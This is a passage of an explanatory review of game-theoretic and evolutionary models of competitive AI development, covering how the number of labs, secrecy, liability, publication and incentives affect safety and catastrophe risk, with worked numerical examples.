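UChicago Harris also reports that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slowly, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. Suppose one of the two firms in the example binds itself to put only 18 percent of its resources into speed. The other then chooses 21.0 percent instead of 21.9, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 21.9 to 19.6 percent. After allowing for interest, the committed firm's expected payoff rises slightly, from 12.4 to 12.8, but its rival's rises to 16.1,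 so each firm would rather the other made the commitment.

A government project that puts safety ahead of speed could help in a similar way, by giving private firms a reason to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that such projects, like consolidation and limits on resources, improve welfare only in some environments. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms in their model make a single, final decision, like the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

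### When only the most reckless firm matters

Polborn, who co-wrote that paper, had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), danger is greatest with two competitors and falls as more join.

Each firm in this model has its own version of a technology and chooses how powerful to make it. A catastrophe ruins everyone if any version exceeds some unknown limit, so only the most powerful version affects the risk. If no version exceeds the limit, the firms compete for a prize, and Tullock's formula gives each firm's chance of winning, with power in place of spending. A firm that is more cautious than a rival makes nobody safer and only hurts its own chances, so it will make its version more powerful until it matches the rival's. All the firms end up equally reckless,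 and the firm that most wants to win determines the level.

Suppose a catastrophe costs each firm 1, winning is worth w, and losing safely is worth nothing. If the risk rises in proportion to power and α measures how decisive power is, the lowest risk in equilibrium is:

risk = 1 / (1 + n²(1 + w/n) / ((n − 1)αw))

With w = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk is 6.7 percent for two firms and 6.1 percent for three. A single firm would take no risk.

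The number of competitors matters differently here because of who bears the extra risk. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. In Polborn's model, a firm that goes further than its rivals bears all the risk it adds, however many rivals it has. It gains less by going further when it has more rivals, because a small advantage is less likely to beat them all.

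With many firms, the formula can understate the risk because it accounts only for small departures from equilibrium. With ten firms it gives a risk of 2.6 percent, but at that level one firm would gain by more than doubling its power. The lowest risk at which no firm would gain this way is about 3.4 percent. The risk still falls as firms join, but by less than the formula implies. Polborn's general proof relies on the same incomplete condition.

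The result also requires that the gain from winning be no larger than the loss from a catastrophe, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5 or less. Complete recklessness is always another equilibrium, because a careful firm gains nothing from restraint if every rival has abandoned it.

### Three hurdles for a month of delay

Gan uses a model to work out how much safer another month must make the world before a lab will accept the delay. In the model, each of n labs chooses what fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and a slower pace leaves more time for safety research.

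The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole transition, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H when all labs slow down together.

Under a common rule, every lab slows equally, so none falls behind the others. Each month of delay lowers the labs' payoff by a fraction r, the monthly discount rate, and raises it by a fraction V through better odds of survival. The labs accept a month of delay if V is at least r.

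**When each lab decides alone and there is no prize for speed**, a lab that delays by a month still loses r. Because it causes only 1/n of the industry's hazard, its delay lowers the total hazard by V/n. It will delay if V is at least nr.

**In a race**, the lab also loses ground. In Gan's contest success function, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by e^κ, where κ measures how much an early arrival matters. Among equal labs, one month of delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by about κ(n − 1)/n². Suppose the prize is worth Π and each lab is worth B without it, and let π = Π/(Π + nB) be the prize's share of everything at stake. The lost chance then costs the lab a fraction κ(n − 1)π/n of its payoff. It accepts the month only if V/n covers this as well as r, which means:

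V ≥ nr + κ(n − 1)π

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and the prize at three times B. With three labs, π is one half. The hurdle is then 0.25 percent a month under a common rule and 0.75 percent without a contest. In a race, the contest adds 7.5 percentage points, which raises the hurdle to about 8.3 percent a month.

| Regime | Hurdle per month | Research share of computing power | Length of transition | Probability of catastrophe |
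|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In this calibration, a month of delay is worth more when research is fast, so a lab with a higher hurdle stops slowing down while research is still at a faster pace. Adding a fourth lab raises the hurdle because each lab then has three rivals to overtake instead of two, and this outweighs the effect of the prize becoming a smaller share of the stakes. Adding a fifth lab has no further effect, because with four labs 95 percent of computing power already goes to research and the other 5 percent is fixed for safety work.

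### Which of these numbers are results

The 75 percent for three labs is an input that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. He then chose κ so that three racing labs would put half their computing power into research. Only the other rows are results, and they depend on those choices. Three labs would face a risk of 49 percent if early arrival mattered half as much, and 81 percent if it mattered twice as much.

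The common rule is an extreme case too, since 0.06 percent is close to stopping research altogether. The labs' payoff also excludes the revenue they earn along the way. If a common rule could delay the end of the transition by no more than 12 months, it could at best reduce the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

Gan tries a milder scenario, in which racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three labs choose a research share of a half, because impatience and the shared hazard alone push them beyond it. The calibration also fails if the transition takes less than about 13 months, because the monthly risk is then so high that hurrying through has its own safety benefit.

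The share of the risk attributed to the contest for the prize depends on which change is calculated first. Removing the contest cuts the risk from 75 percent to 12 percent. If the contest stays but each lab counts all the hazard that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent. Making both changes lowers it to 6 percent. The contest therefore explains 91 percent of the 69-point drop if it is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, for an average of 65 percent. The effects of the contest and of ignoring some of the hazard multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. In the milder scenario, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, so it is no longer the larger cause.

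### What a new firm brings with it

Whether an extra firm makes the race more dangerous, and by how much, depends on two assumptions: whether the firm adds its own resources or takes a share of existing ones, and whether it adds its own hazard or takes a share of the existing hazard.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study a fixed pool of resources, as when a start-up hires researchers from established labs and rents chips those labs would have used. A company that enters with new capital and its own chips adds to the pool. If three firms share the pool in the earlier example and every newcomer brings as much as each of them has, the extra resources mostly change how soon the danger arrives. Ten firms would reach AGI after 1.6 years on average instead of 5.7, and the risk would be 30.4 percent instead of 29.3.

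In Gan's model each lab has its own computing power, so adding a lab never slows the others down. But the results above assume that the total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are, so if one dangerous project were split into two, each would be half as dangerous as the original. Although this assumption isolates how adding labs affects incentives, a fourth lab training its own systems would probably create some new danger.

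Gan therefore also works out the case in which each lab keeps the hazard it has when there are three. An extra lab then no longer shrinks the share of its own hazard that each lab counts, and the racing hurdle becomes:

V ≥ 3r + 3κ(n − 1)π/n

This is highest with three labs. Beyond that, each lab has so small a chance at the prize that it has less reason to hurry. Gan's equations give roughly these results:

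| Labs | Hurdle per month | Research share per lab | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 35% | 87% |

Labs in a field of five are exactly as cautious as labs in a field of two, but the cumulative hazard is two and a half times as large because there are more labs. This increase is a numerical result, not a theorem, so with other numbers extra caution might outweigh the danger from additional labs.

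A regulator who saw each lab slow down as the field grew could therefore be wrong to conclude that the total danger had fallen, because that also depends on how much hazard the newcomers added. Similarly, merging two labs reduces the danger most if it closes one of two hazardous projects, and less if both continue under one owner.

### Publishing every finding at once

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the contest would disappear without any limit on research. All labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead, and each of the n labs would win the prize with probability 1/n whatever it did.

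Publication also corrects the second distortion. When labs have separate frontiers, a lab that slows down suffers the full delay to its own progress but removes only 1/n of the hazard. On a shared frontier, its research changes the arrival date and the hazard for everyone by the same proportion. The lab therefore compares the whole value of a month with r, as it would under a common rule. In the three-lab calibration, average research falls to the same 0.06 percent, compared with 0.33 percent if only the contest disappears.

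Gan presents this as an ideal case and lists ways real releases fall short of it. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes. Research that stays private gives labs a reason to hurry again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Gan interprets the catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the calculation does not include harm from people who misuse what the labs publish.

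In this model, openness makes the race safer because labs nearly stop doing capability research once it can no longer put them ahead. That is also a problem for anyone who favours openness as a way to speed up progress. Openness would do less for safety if a lab valued progress for its own sake, or earned enough from better models to keep improving them alongside its rivals.

### Requiring more safety work

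Another option is to require more safety research without limiting speed. Gan models raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. With three labs, this would cut the risk from 75 to about 46 percent if their pace stayed the same. But the labs respond by moving all their remaining computing power into capability research, so the risk falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4 percent. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, so in the model it would not change the racing hurdle.

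*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) considers one lab under a regulator, where the extra computing power for safety can come from customers instead of capability research. This leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule tested that also slows research. This lab has no rivals, though, and in a race some of the benefit would be lost unless the regulator also kept labs from speeding up.

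### One firm's restraint

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that applies to every lab. When one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. Similarly, if one lab cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

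By Gan's formulas, cutting research to 0.06 percent also lowers the lab's chance of winning from a third to about 1 percent. The world is safer, but the lab's expected payoff still falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles.

If one lab slows down, its rivals may not follow. When n labs start out equal and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times what each lab is worth without it. With two labs, that condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much. In Gan's calibration it is worth exactly three times as much, so a slight slowdown brings no response. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times as much. If the prize is below the threshold, the others speed up, because the lab that slows leaves them more to compete for.

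## Can rivals slow down without an enforcer?

The labs in Gan's model each choose one pace and keep it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) instead models two profit-seeking firms that can watch each other and respond. No government or contract binds them.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (its maximum) and can change it at any time. Its capability is its total past progress, so one unit of capability equals a year of full-speed work. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A pause removes this risk only once the threshold has caught up.

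A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate:

exp(αA − βB)

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Development costs nothing.

Suppose that α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, the interest rate r is 30 percent and g is one half. These are the numbers from the paper's own example, with time rescaled to years. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If two level firms at the threshold race for ever, their profits grow at α − β, or 10 percent a year, until disaster strikes. If both pace, moving at speed g, their profits grow half as fast but never end. As multiples of current yearly profit, the two paths are worth:

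- **Racing:** 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)
- **Pacing:** 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth 4 years of profit. Racing is worth more if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5 percent a year, and less if λ is above it.

In the paper's racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then keep to speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to slow down and let it do so. A firm that speeds up gains no lead, because its rival sees the change at once and matches it. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium whenever the firms prefer it to racing.

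Racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. A leader at the threshold could avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to speed g. But if its rival will race regardless, a leader that slows down gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, which is 10 percent a year, so it will keep racing unless λ is higher than that.

The table applies the paper's formulas to this example.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of racing (pacing is worth 4.0) | Equilibrium profiles | Longest pause that level firms accept | Largest lead a leader at the threshold gives up | Longest hidden lag that allows pacing |
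|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.2 | Racing | None | None | None |
| 6% | 3.8 | Both | 4 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 9% | 3.4 | Both | 15 months | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
| 12% | 3.1 | Pacing | 22 months | Any | Any |

At 4 percent, both firms prefer to race, even though they face a one in three chance of disaster within ten years and certain disaster eventually, so better coordination between them would not help. Only someone who counted losses beyond the firms' profits would want to stop them.

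At 9 percent, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. Suppose the leader is at the threshold, one year's work ahead. If it slows down, its rival draws level after two years. Slowing down is worth 3.70 to the leader if the rival then paces too, and 3.40 if the rival keeps racing. Never slowing down is worth 3.45. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks the chance that its rival will then pace too is at least 17 percent.

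Pacing also has to start early enough. At 9 percent, level firms that have overshot the threshold will pause only if safety research can catch up within 15 months. If it takes longer, they race forever, even under the pacing profile.

In this model, a wide capability gap makes restraint harder when the hazard is moderate. The leader has to give up its lead to get its rival to slow down, and a big lead is too valuable for that. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, by contrast, a leader that is far ahead can be careful and still win.

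Firms could also agree to pace and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement. The threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then each firm's best response to a rival that races. The threat sustains the agreement whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

### Why faster safety research does not end the race

Faster safety research reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits on the hazard fall from 5 and 10 percent to 1 and 2 percent. A constant hazard of 9 percent would then rule out the racing profile.

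The hazard may instead start at zero and grow as the frontier moves further past the threshold. Faster safety research then also makes racing less dangerous, because the frontier pulls ahead of the threshold more slowly. Suppose each year of full-speed work beyond the threshold adds 3 percentage points to the yearly hazard. The effective hazard, meaning the constant rate that would make racing worth the same, is 5.1 percent when g is 0.5 and 1.3 percent when g is 0.9. It stays between the two limits, so both profiles remain equilibria. In this example, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1, unless each year's work adds more than 4 points.

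Greater patience also favours pacing when the hazard builds up in this way, because patient firms give more weight to the high hazards late in a race.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm can match its rival's acceleration only if it notices it. In an extension of the model, a firm releases each new system after a fixed lag, and the system is visible, profitable and risky only from its release. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the lag, and keeps that lead even if its rival then races too.

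The last column of the table shows the longest lag that pacing can survive. At a hazard of 6 percent, pacing fails if firms can hide more than 11 months of progress, while at 9 percent it fails only if they can hide more than six years. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

With a lag of any length, two level firms can also be stuck racing, whatever the hazard. If only one slows down, it loses profits without changing the frontier or the hazard. The equilibrium test here is weaker than in the result without a lag, because it does not require each firm's plan to be sensible after every possible history.

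The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the lag. Better information about rivals lets firms in this model hold back without fear of falling behind, whereas in the research races without safety it made a small lead more decisive, through epsilon-preemption. The extension assumes that unreleased systems are harmless. If they could cause a disaster before release, secrecy would hide that danger as well as a firm's progress.

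Transparency can also backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Suppose both firms would stop at once if each were sure that the other was willing to stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium still ends in disaster. If trust is middling, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. In this middle range, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. That equilibrium returns only when detection is fast enough.

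### When the catastrophe drops out of the comparison

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two contenders can each deploy artificial general intelligence at a cost of I. Deployment is safe with probability p and then produces a prize V, of which the contender that moves second gets a share S. If it is unsafe, each contender loses D, whoever deployed. The expected payoffs are:

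- **Moving first:** (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- **Moving second:** SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in both, so it cancels when a contender compares them. As long as S is below a half, moving first is better if:

V > I/((1 − 2S)p)

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, p is 0.6, D is 200 and the winner takes everything. Moving first has an expected payoff of −30 and moving second has one of −80, so each contender rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −110 and −160, but moving first is still better by 50.

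When D, the severity of the disaster, is 200, a contender with no rival deploys only if V is above 150, but one with a rival deploys if V is above 17. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region. If D doubles, the upper value rises to 283 and the lower one stays at 17.

A contender that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system would be safe 60 percent of the time and its rival's would be safe only 50 percent of the time, its advantage from moving first rises from 50 to 70, and to 90 if D doubles. So an accident that made both contenders expect a worse disaster could speed up the race.

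### Charging for disaster or sharing the prize

One remedy is to hold only the contender that deploys an unsafe system liable, so that the cost no longer cancels out of its decision. In the example, a liability of 200 would raise the value at which contenders deploy from 17 to 150. A liability of 400, or 2D, would raise it to 283, the value at which deployment benefits the two contenders jointly.

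Nobody could collect such a liability after an existential catastrophe. The paper therefore proposes that developers post the money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the formula, a developer pays the liability only when its system proves unsafe, which happens 40 percent of the time, but it would forfeit the deposit every time it deployed without a certificate. A deposit of 160 would therefore deter as strongly as a liability of 400. That is still more than the prize is worth, and the paper concedes that no company or state could cover the full cost of global ruin.

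The other remedy is to raise S, the follower's share of the prize, for example with a windfall clause. To match the liability of 2D, the follower would have to receive 47 percent. With S at 40 percent, contenders would still deploy for a prize of 100. The only private cost of deploying is the 10 that a contender spends, so the advantage of winning would have to be very small to deter them.

### What each model assumes about the rival

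The loss from disaster cancels only because the comparison assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that a contender expects its rival to deploy with probability q if it waits, and that the payoff is zero if neither deploys. Waiting is then worth −80q, so deploying, at −30, is better only if q is above 37.5 percent. If D doubles, q has to be above 69 percent. A worse disaster therefore does deter a contender that thinks its rival might also wait.

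*Strategic Preemption* defends its assumption by distinguishing a race already under way from RAND's game, in which countries decide whether to start one. But the racing equilibrium in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also describes a race under way, and when the hazard is moderate, that model also has another equilibrium. Firms will race if they expect each other to race, but this doesn't prove that they must expect it.

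The models also differ in what a firm can do after its rival moves. In *Strategic Preemption*, deployment is irreversible and leaves the rival with almost nothing, so the threat of a later response can't deter it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the loser of a sprint stays in business and can race in return. Repeated racing seems to better describe successive AI releases, while preemption better describes a final step that would give one developer lasting control. *Strategic Preemption* similarly predicts that reliable monitoring would calm the early part of the race, but that a laggard that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

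### Launching too early or waiting too long

Many accidents caused by one AI firm would leave its rival in business. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch a product now, or test it privately and decide later. If a launched product proves unsafe, its maker pays a liability and withdraws it. If it proves safe, its maker keeps more than half the market when the rival launches later.

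Suppose a product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. If it has the whole market, it earns its maker 100 per period if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not, so an untested launch loses 10 on average in the first period. If tests are perfect, the firms would maximize their combined profit by waiting for the results. But if both products turn out to be safe, a firm that launches first keeps 80 percent of the market instead of 50.

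The value of this head start depends on how similar the firms' technologies are. If the risks are independent, both products are safe 20 percent of the time, and the head start is worth 6. Neither firm would launch alone, because it would lose 10, but each would launch if its rival did, because sharing the market halves the loss. If the technologies are so similar that both products are safe or both are unsafe, both are safe 45 percent of the time, and the head start is worth 13.5. Each firm then launches whatever its rival does, and makes an average of 17.5 over the two periods, compared with 22.5 if both had waited.

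When tests are poor, similarity can have the opposite effect, because a firm can learn from its rival's launch whether its own product is safe. Suppose the technologies are perfectly correlated, the chance that they are unsafe is 62 percent, tests catch 70 percent of unsafe products, and the first to launch keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms launch at once, each makes 7 on average. If both wait, each makes 3. If only one launches, it loses 1 and the firm that waits makes 15. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait.

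This wait is too long only when judged by the firms' joint profits. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to the public is large enough and both periods count about equally, society is better off when neither firm launches without testing. They recommend liability that rises with that harm, but this would not remove the advantage of being first. They therefore also suggest supporting open-weight models, which could weaken that advantage, and helping academic researchers develop more varied technologies.

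### What a third contender would change

The models in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Strategic Preemption* have exactly two players, but Fudenberg and Koh extend one result of *Racing to Ruin* to any number of firms. If everyone sees immediately when a firm stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past a certain limit. Each firm that stops at that limit knows that the others will see it and stop too, down to the last one.

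The rest of this subsection is inference from the models' formulas. A third firm could raise that limit. If profits depend on market share, then under the contest function Fudenberg and Koh use as their leading example, a small advance is worth more to a firm with a smaller share. When two firms are evenly matched, each has half the market still to win, and with three, each has two thirds. If the hazard rises in proportion to capability, adding the third firm would raise the limit by one third.

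In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the effect of adding a third firm depends on how much it hurts the others' profits. If its progress lowers each rival's profits at the same rate β as the second firm's does, profits in the example would not grow at all when all three race. The firms would then prefer pacing at any hazard above zero, instead of only above 5 percent. Racing would still be an equilibrium up to 10 percent, because a leader that slows down alone gives up as much growth as before. The third firm would therefore increase the gain from pacing without making pacing any more certain. If the second and third firms together did only as much harm as the second did alone, neither threshold would change.

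A third firm would also make restraint more fragile. When two firms are level at the front and both race, neither can reduce the hazard by slowing down alone, and an extra firm makes such a tie more likely. One firm that hides its progress for too long could undermine the arrangement for the other two. Pacing would let a newcomer catch up, which would reduce the incumbents' profits and might attract more entrants. In Gan's model too, if one of three equal labs slows down slightly, the others do not respond.

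*Strategic Preemption* claims that its cancellation result still holds with more players but leaves the formal treatment to later work. The claim is correct if at least one rival is certain to deploy, and adding rivals makes it more likely that at least one will. In the example, a contender with one rival deploys if it thinks the chance that the rival will deploy is above 37.5 percent. If rivals decide independently, that threshold falls to about 21 percent for each of two rivals and about 5 percent for each of nine.

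With three contenders, the remedies would also have to be larger. The liability that accounts for everyone's losses rises from 2D to 3D, and under prize-sharing the winner would have to give away 64 percent of the prize instead of 47 percent.

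## What happens when developers copy whoever is doing best?

In the models so far, contenders work out which strategy is best for them, whereas in evolutionary models they just tend to copy strategies that are doing well. Biologists developed this approach to explain animal behaviour, including the fights that Maynard Smith modelled as wars of attrition. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies it to AI development.

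### A race in rounds

A team that always works safely needs W rounds to finish the race. In each round it pays c for safety and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1. The market for AI products brings in b per round, which the teams share in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a final prize, B, and teams that tie share it.

A team that is unsafe throughout has a probability d of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. There is also a probability p in each round that someone discovers the unsafe work, in which case the unsafe teams earn nothing for that round and the safe teams share the market.

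If j of the n teams are safe and the rest are not, their expected payoffs per round, before the prize and the risk of disaster, are:

- **Unsafe team:** (1 − p)·s·b/(j + s(n − j))
- **Safe team:** (1 − p)·b/(j + s(n − j)) + p·b/j − c

If every team is safe, each earns b/n − c.

Suppose b = 6, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p = 0.2. In a race between one safe team and one unsafe team, the unsafe team earns 2.88 per round and the safe team earns 2.12. With four safe teams and one unsafe team, the unsafe team earns 1.31 per round and each safe team earns only 0.17.

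The next case adds a prize of 10,000 for a race of 100 rounds. A lone unsafe team finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, which is worth 150 per round. The table gives total payoffs per round when the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

| Situation | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Every team is safe | 52 | 20 |
| Every team is unsafe | 31 | 12 |
| The only unsafe team | 61 | 61 |
| A safe team with one unsafe rival | 2.1 | 0.2 |

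The teams do better if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe, but each team does better by being unsafe, whatever the others do. The incentive to be unsafe is stronger with five teams than with two. A team that abandons safety while its rivals stay careful raises its payoff by 18 percent in a race of two, but triples it in a race of five, because it takes the whole prize instead of a fifth.

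### Which strategy spreads

Han and colleagues imagine a population of 100 teams that meet in races at random. From time to time, a team compares its average payoff with another team's and copies that team's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), where x is how much more the other team earns and β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. If β = 0.1, a team has a 73 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 more and a 95 percent chance of copying one that earns 30 more. Teams also occasionally try a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

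In a large population, safe play spreads more easily than unsafe play if safe teams earn more on average than unsafe ones, counting every possible number of safe rivals, from none to n − 1, as equally likely. Game theorists call this condition risk dominance.

In a short race, the prize matters much more than the income from each round. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too, in which case it earns B/(nW) per round. An unsafe team always gets a share unless disaster strikes, and divides the prize only with other unsafe teams. Its payoffs across all the cases therefore add up to (1 − d)·s·(B/W)·Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Safety spreads if:

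d > 1 − 1/(s·n·Hₙ)

The teams are jointly better off if all are safe when:

d > 1 − 1/s

With s = 1.5, the boundaries are:

| Teams in each race | Safety is jointly better if d is above | Safety spreads if d is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Han and colleagues divide short races into three zones. In the compliance zone, where the risk is high, the teams are collectively better off playing safe, and safe play spreads. In the dilemma zone, they are also collectively better off playing safe, but unsafe play spreads. In the innovation zone, where the risk is low, unsafe play spreads and leaves them collectively better off.

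As the number of teams grows, the dilemma zone expands to cover most of the compliance zone, while the innovation zone stays the same size. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Extra teams usually reduce safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model too, but for different reasons.

The innovation zone depends on the model averaging payoffs per round, so that a team that wins the same prize in two thirds of the time earns 1.5 times as much per round. If payoffs were totals per race, a field of unsafe teams would still risk disaster and avoid the cost of safety, but it would win no larger a prize than a field of safe teams.

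The dilemma depends on the winner taking the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that models of AI development mostly assume winner-takes-all races, although real development need not work that way. Suppose the race still ends when the fastest team finishes, but all the teams share the prize in proportion to their speeds, just as they share the market in each round. The same calculation then puts both boundaries at 1 − 1/s for any number of teams, so the dilemma zone disappears and adding teams no longer makes unsafe play more likely to spread.

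### Short races and long ones

Some teams might be conditionally safe, meaning they start safely but switch to unsafe play once a rival has been unsafe. This hardly helps in a short race, because the unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it. It helps more in a long race, because the prize is a small part of what a team earns, so losing it matters little, and a conditionally safe team soon stops losing market share to an unsafe rival.

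The table applies the model's formulas to the running example.

| Teams | Rounds | Safety is jointly better if d is above | Always-safe teams spread if d is above | Conditionally safe teams spread if d is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 33% | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 21% | 39% | 30% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 17% | 22% | 9% |
| 5 | 100 | 35% | 94% | 93% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 68% | 78% | 48% |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 79% | 68% | 16% |

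Longer races make it easier for safety to spread, and it can spread even when the teams would be jointly better off working unsafely. With five teams and a million rounds, conditionally safe teams spread when the risk is above 16 percent, although unsafe work is jointly better at any risk up to 79 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

Two features of the model weaken that advice. First, the joint boundary is so high with five teams because they split a fixed market of 6 per round, so each pays 1 for safety out of an income of 1.2. If the market grew with the number of teams, safety would look much less wasteful. Second, the formulas assign no disaster risk to a conditional team that has switched to unsafe play, even though it plays unsafe in nearly every round. If it faced the same risk as other unsafe teams, conditional safety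 in a very long race would spread exactly where it was jointly better.

Han and colleagues also consider disasters that harm safe rivals. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because a safe team facing an unsafe one has little to lose. In a long race, unsafe play spreads more easily because it now hurts safe competitors. But the model still has only one chance of disaster per race, however many teams are unsafe. If each of five unsafe teams could independently ruin all five, the joint boundary in a short race would fall from about 33 to 8 percent.

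### When punishment does harm

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe teams can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Punishing also slows the team that does it.

Suppose that in a short race between two teams with s = 1.5, a punisher gives up its entire speed of 1 to cut its rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher cannot win, but the rival now takes 198 rounds to finish. By the paper's formula, safe play then spreads when the risk is above 60 percent, rather than 78 percent, so punishment shrinks the dilemma zone even when it also slows the punisher.

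Punishment can make safe play spread even in the innovation zone if it slows the rival more than the punisher. For example, a punisher that loses only 0.3 of its speed moves at 0.7 and overtakes a rival it has slowed to 0.5. At a disaster risk of 10 percent, each of two teams in the running example earns 70 per round if both are unsafe and 52 if both are safe, so punishment would cut their income by about a quarter. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

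Rewards avoid the problem. A team that makes a sacrifice to speed up safe rivals also helps safe teams that make no such sacrifice, so those teams displace it. In the innovation zone, unsafe teams then displace those safe teams, so the reward does no lasting damage. But in the dilemma zone, punishment usually works at least as well, except where giving a reward takes a large sacrifice but is very effective. The paper therefore favours rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

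In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose punishing only teams that break a promise. Before a race, two teams may agree to be safe. If either refuses, neither faces punishment, and a team that was willing to commit also works unsafely, so the race is usually between two unsafe teams. In the running example, when the risk is 10 percent, each team earns 70 in such a race but would earn 52 under an agreement, so both do better without one. When the risk is 60 percent, each earns only 31 without an agreement, so both gain by committing. The teams reach the outcome that is better for both without a regulator having to estimate the risk.

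Punishment must still be strong enough to deter teams that promise safety and then cheat. The proposal also covers only agreements between two teams and leaves larger groups to later work.

These judgements about over-regulation count only the teams' own payoffs. If a disaster in a short race also harmed outsiders by as much as the whole prize is worth, unsafe play would be better for teams and outsiders combined only when the risk was below 17 percent, instead of 33 percent. Punishing unsafe play at risks between 17 and 33 percent would then be beneficial.

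### Firms with many rivals and firms with few

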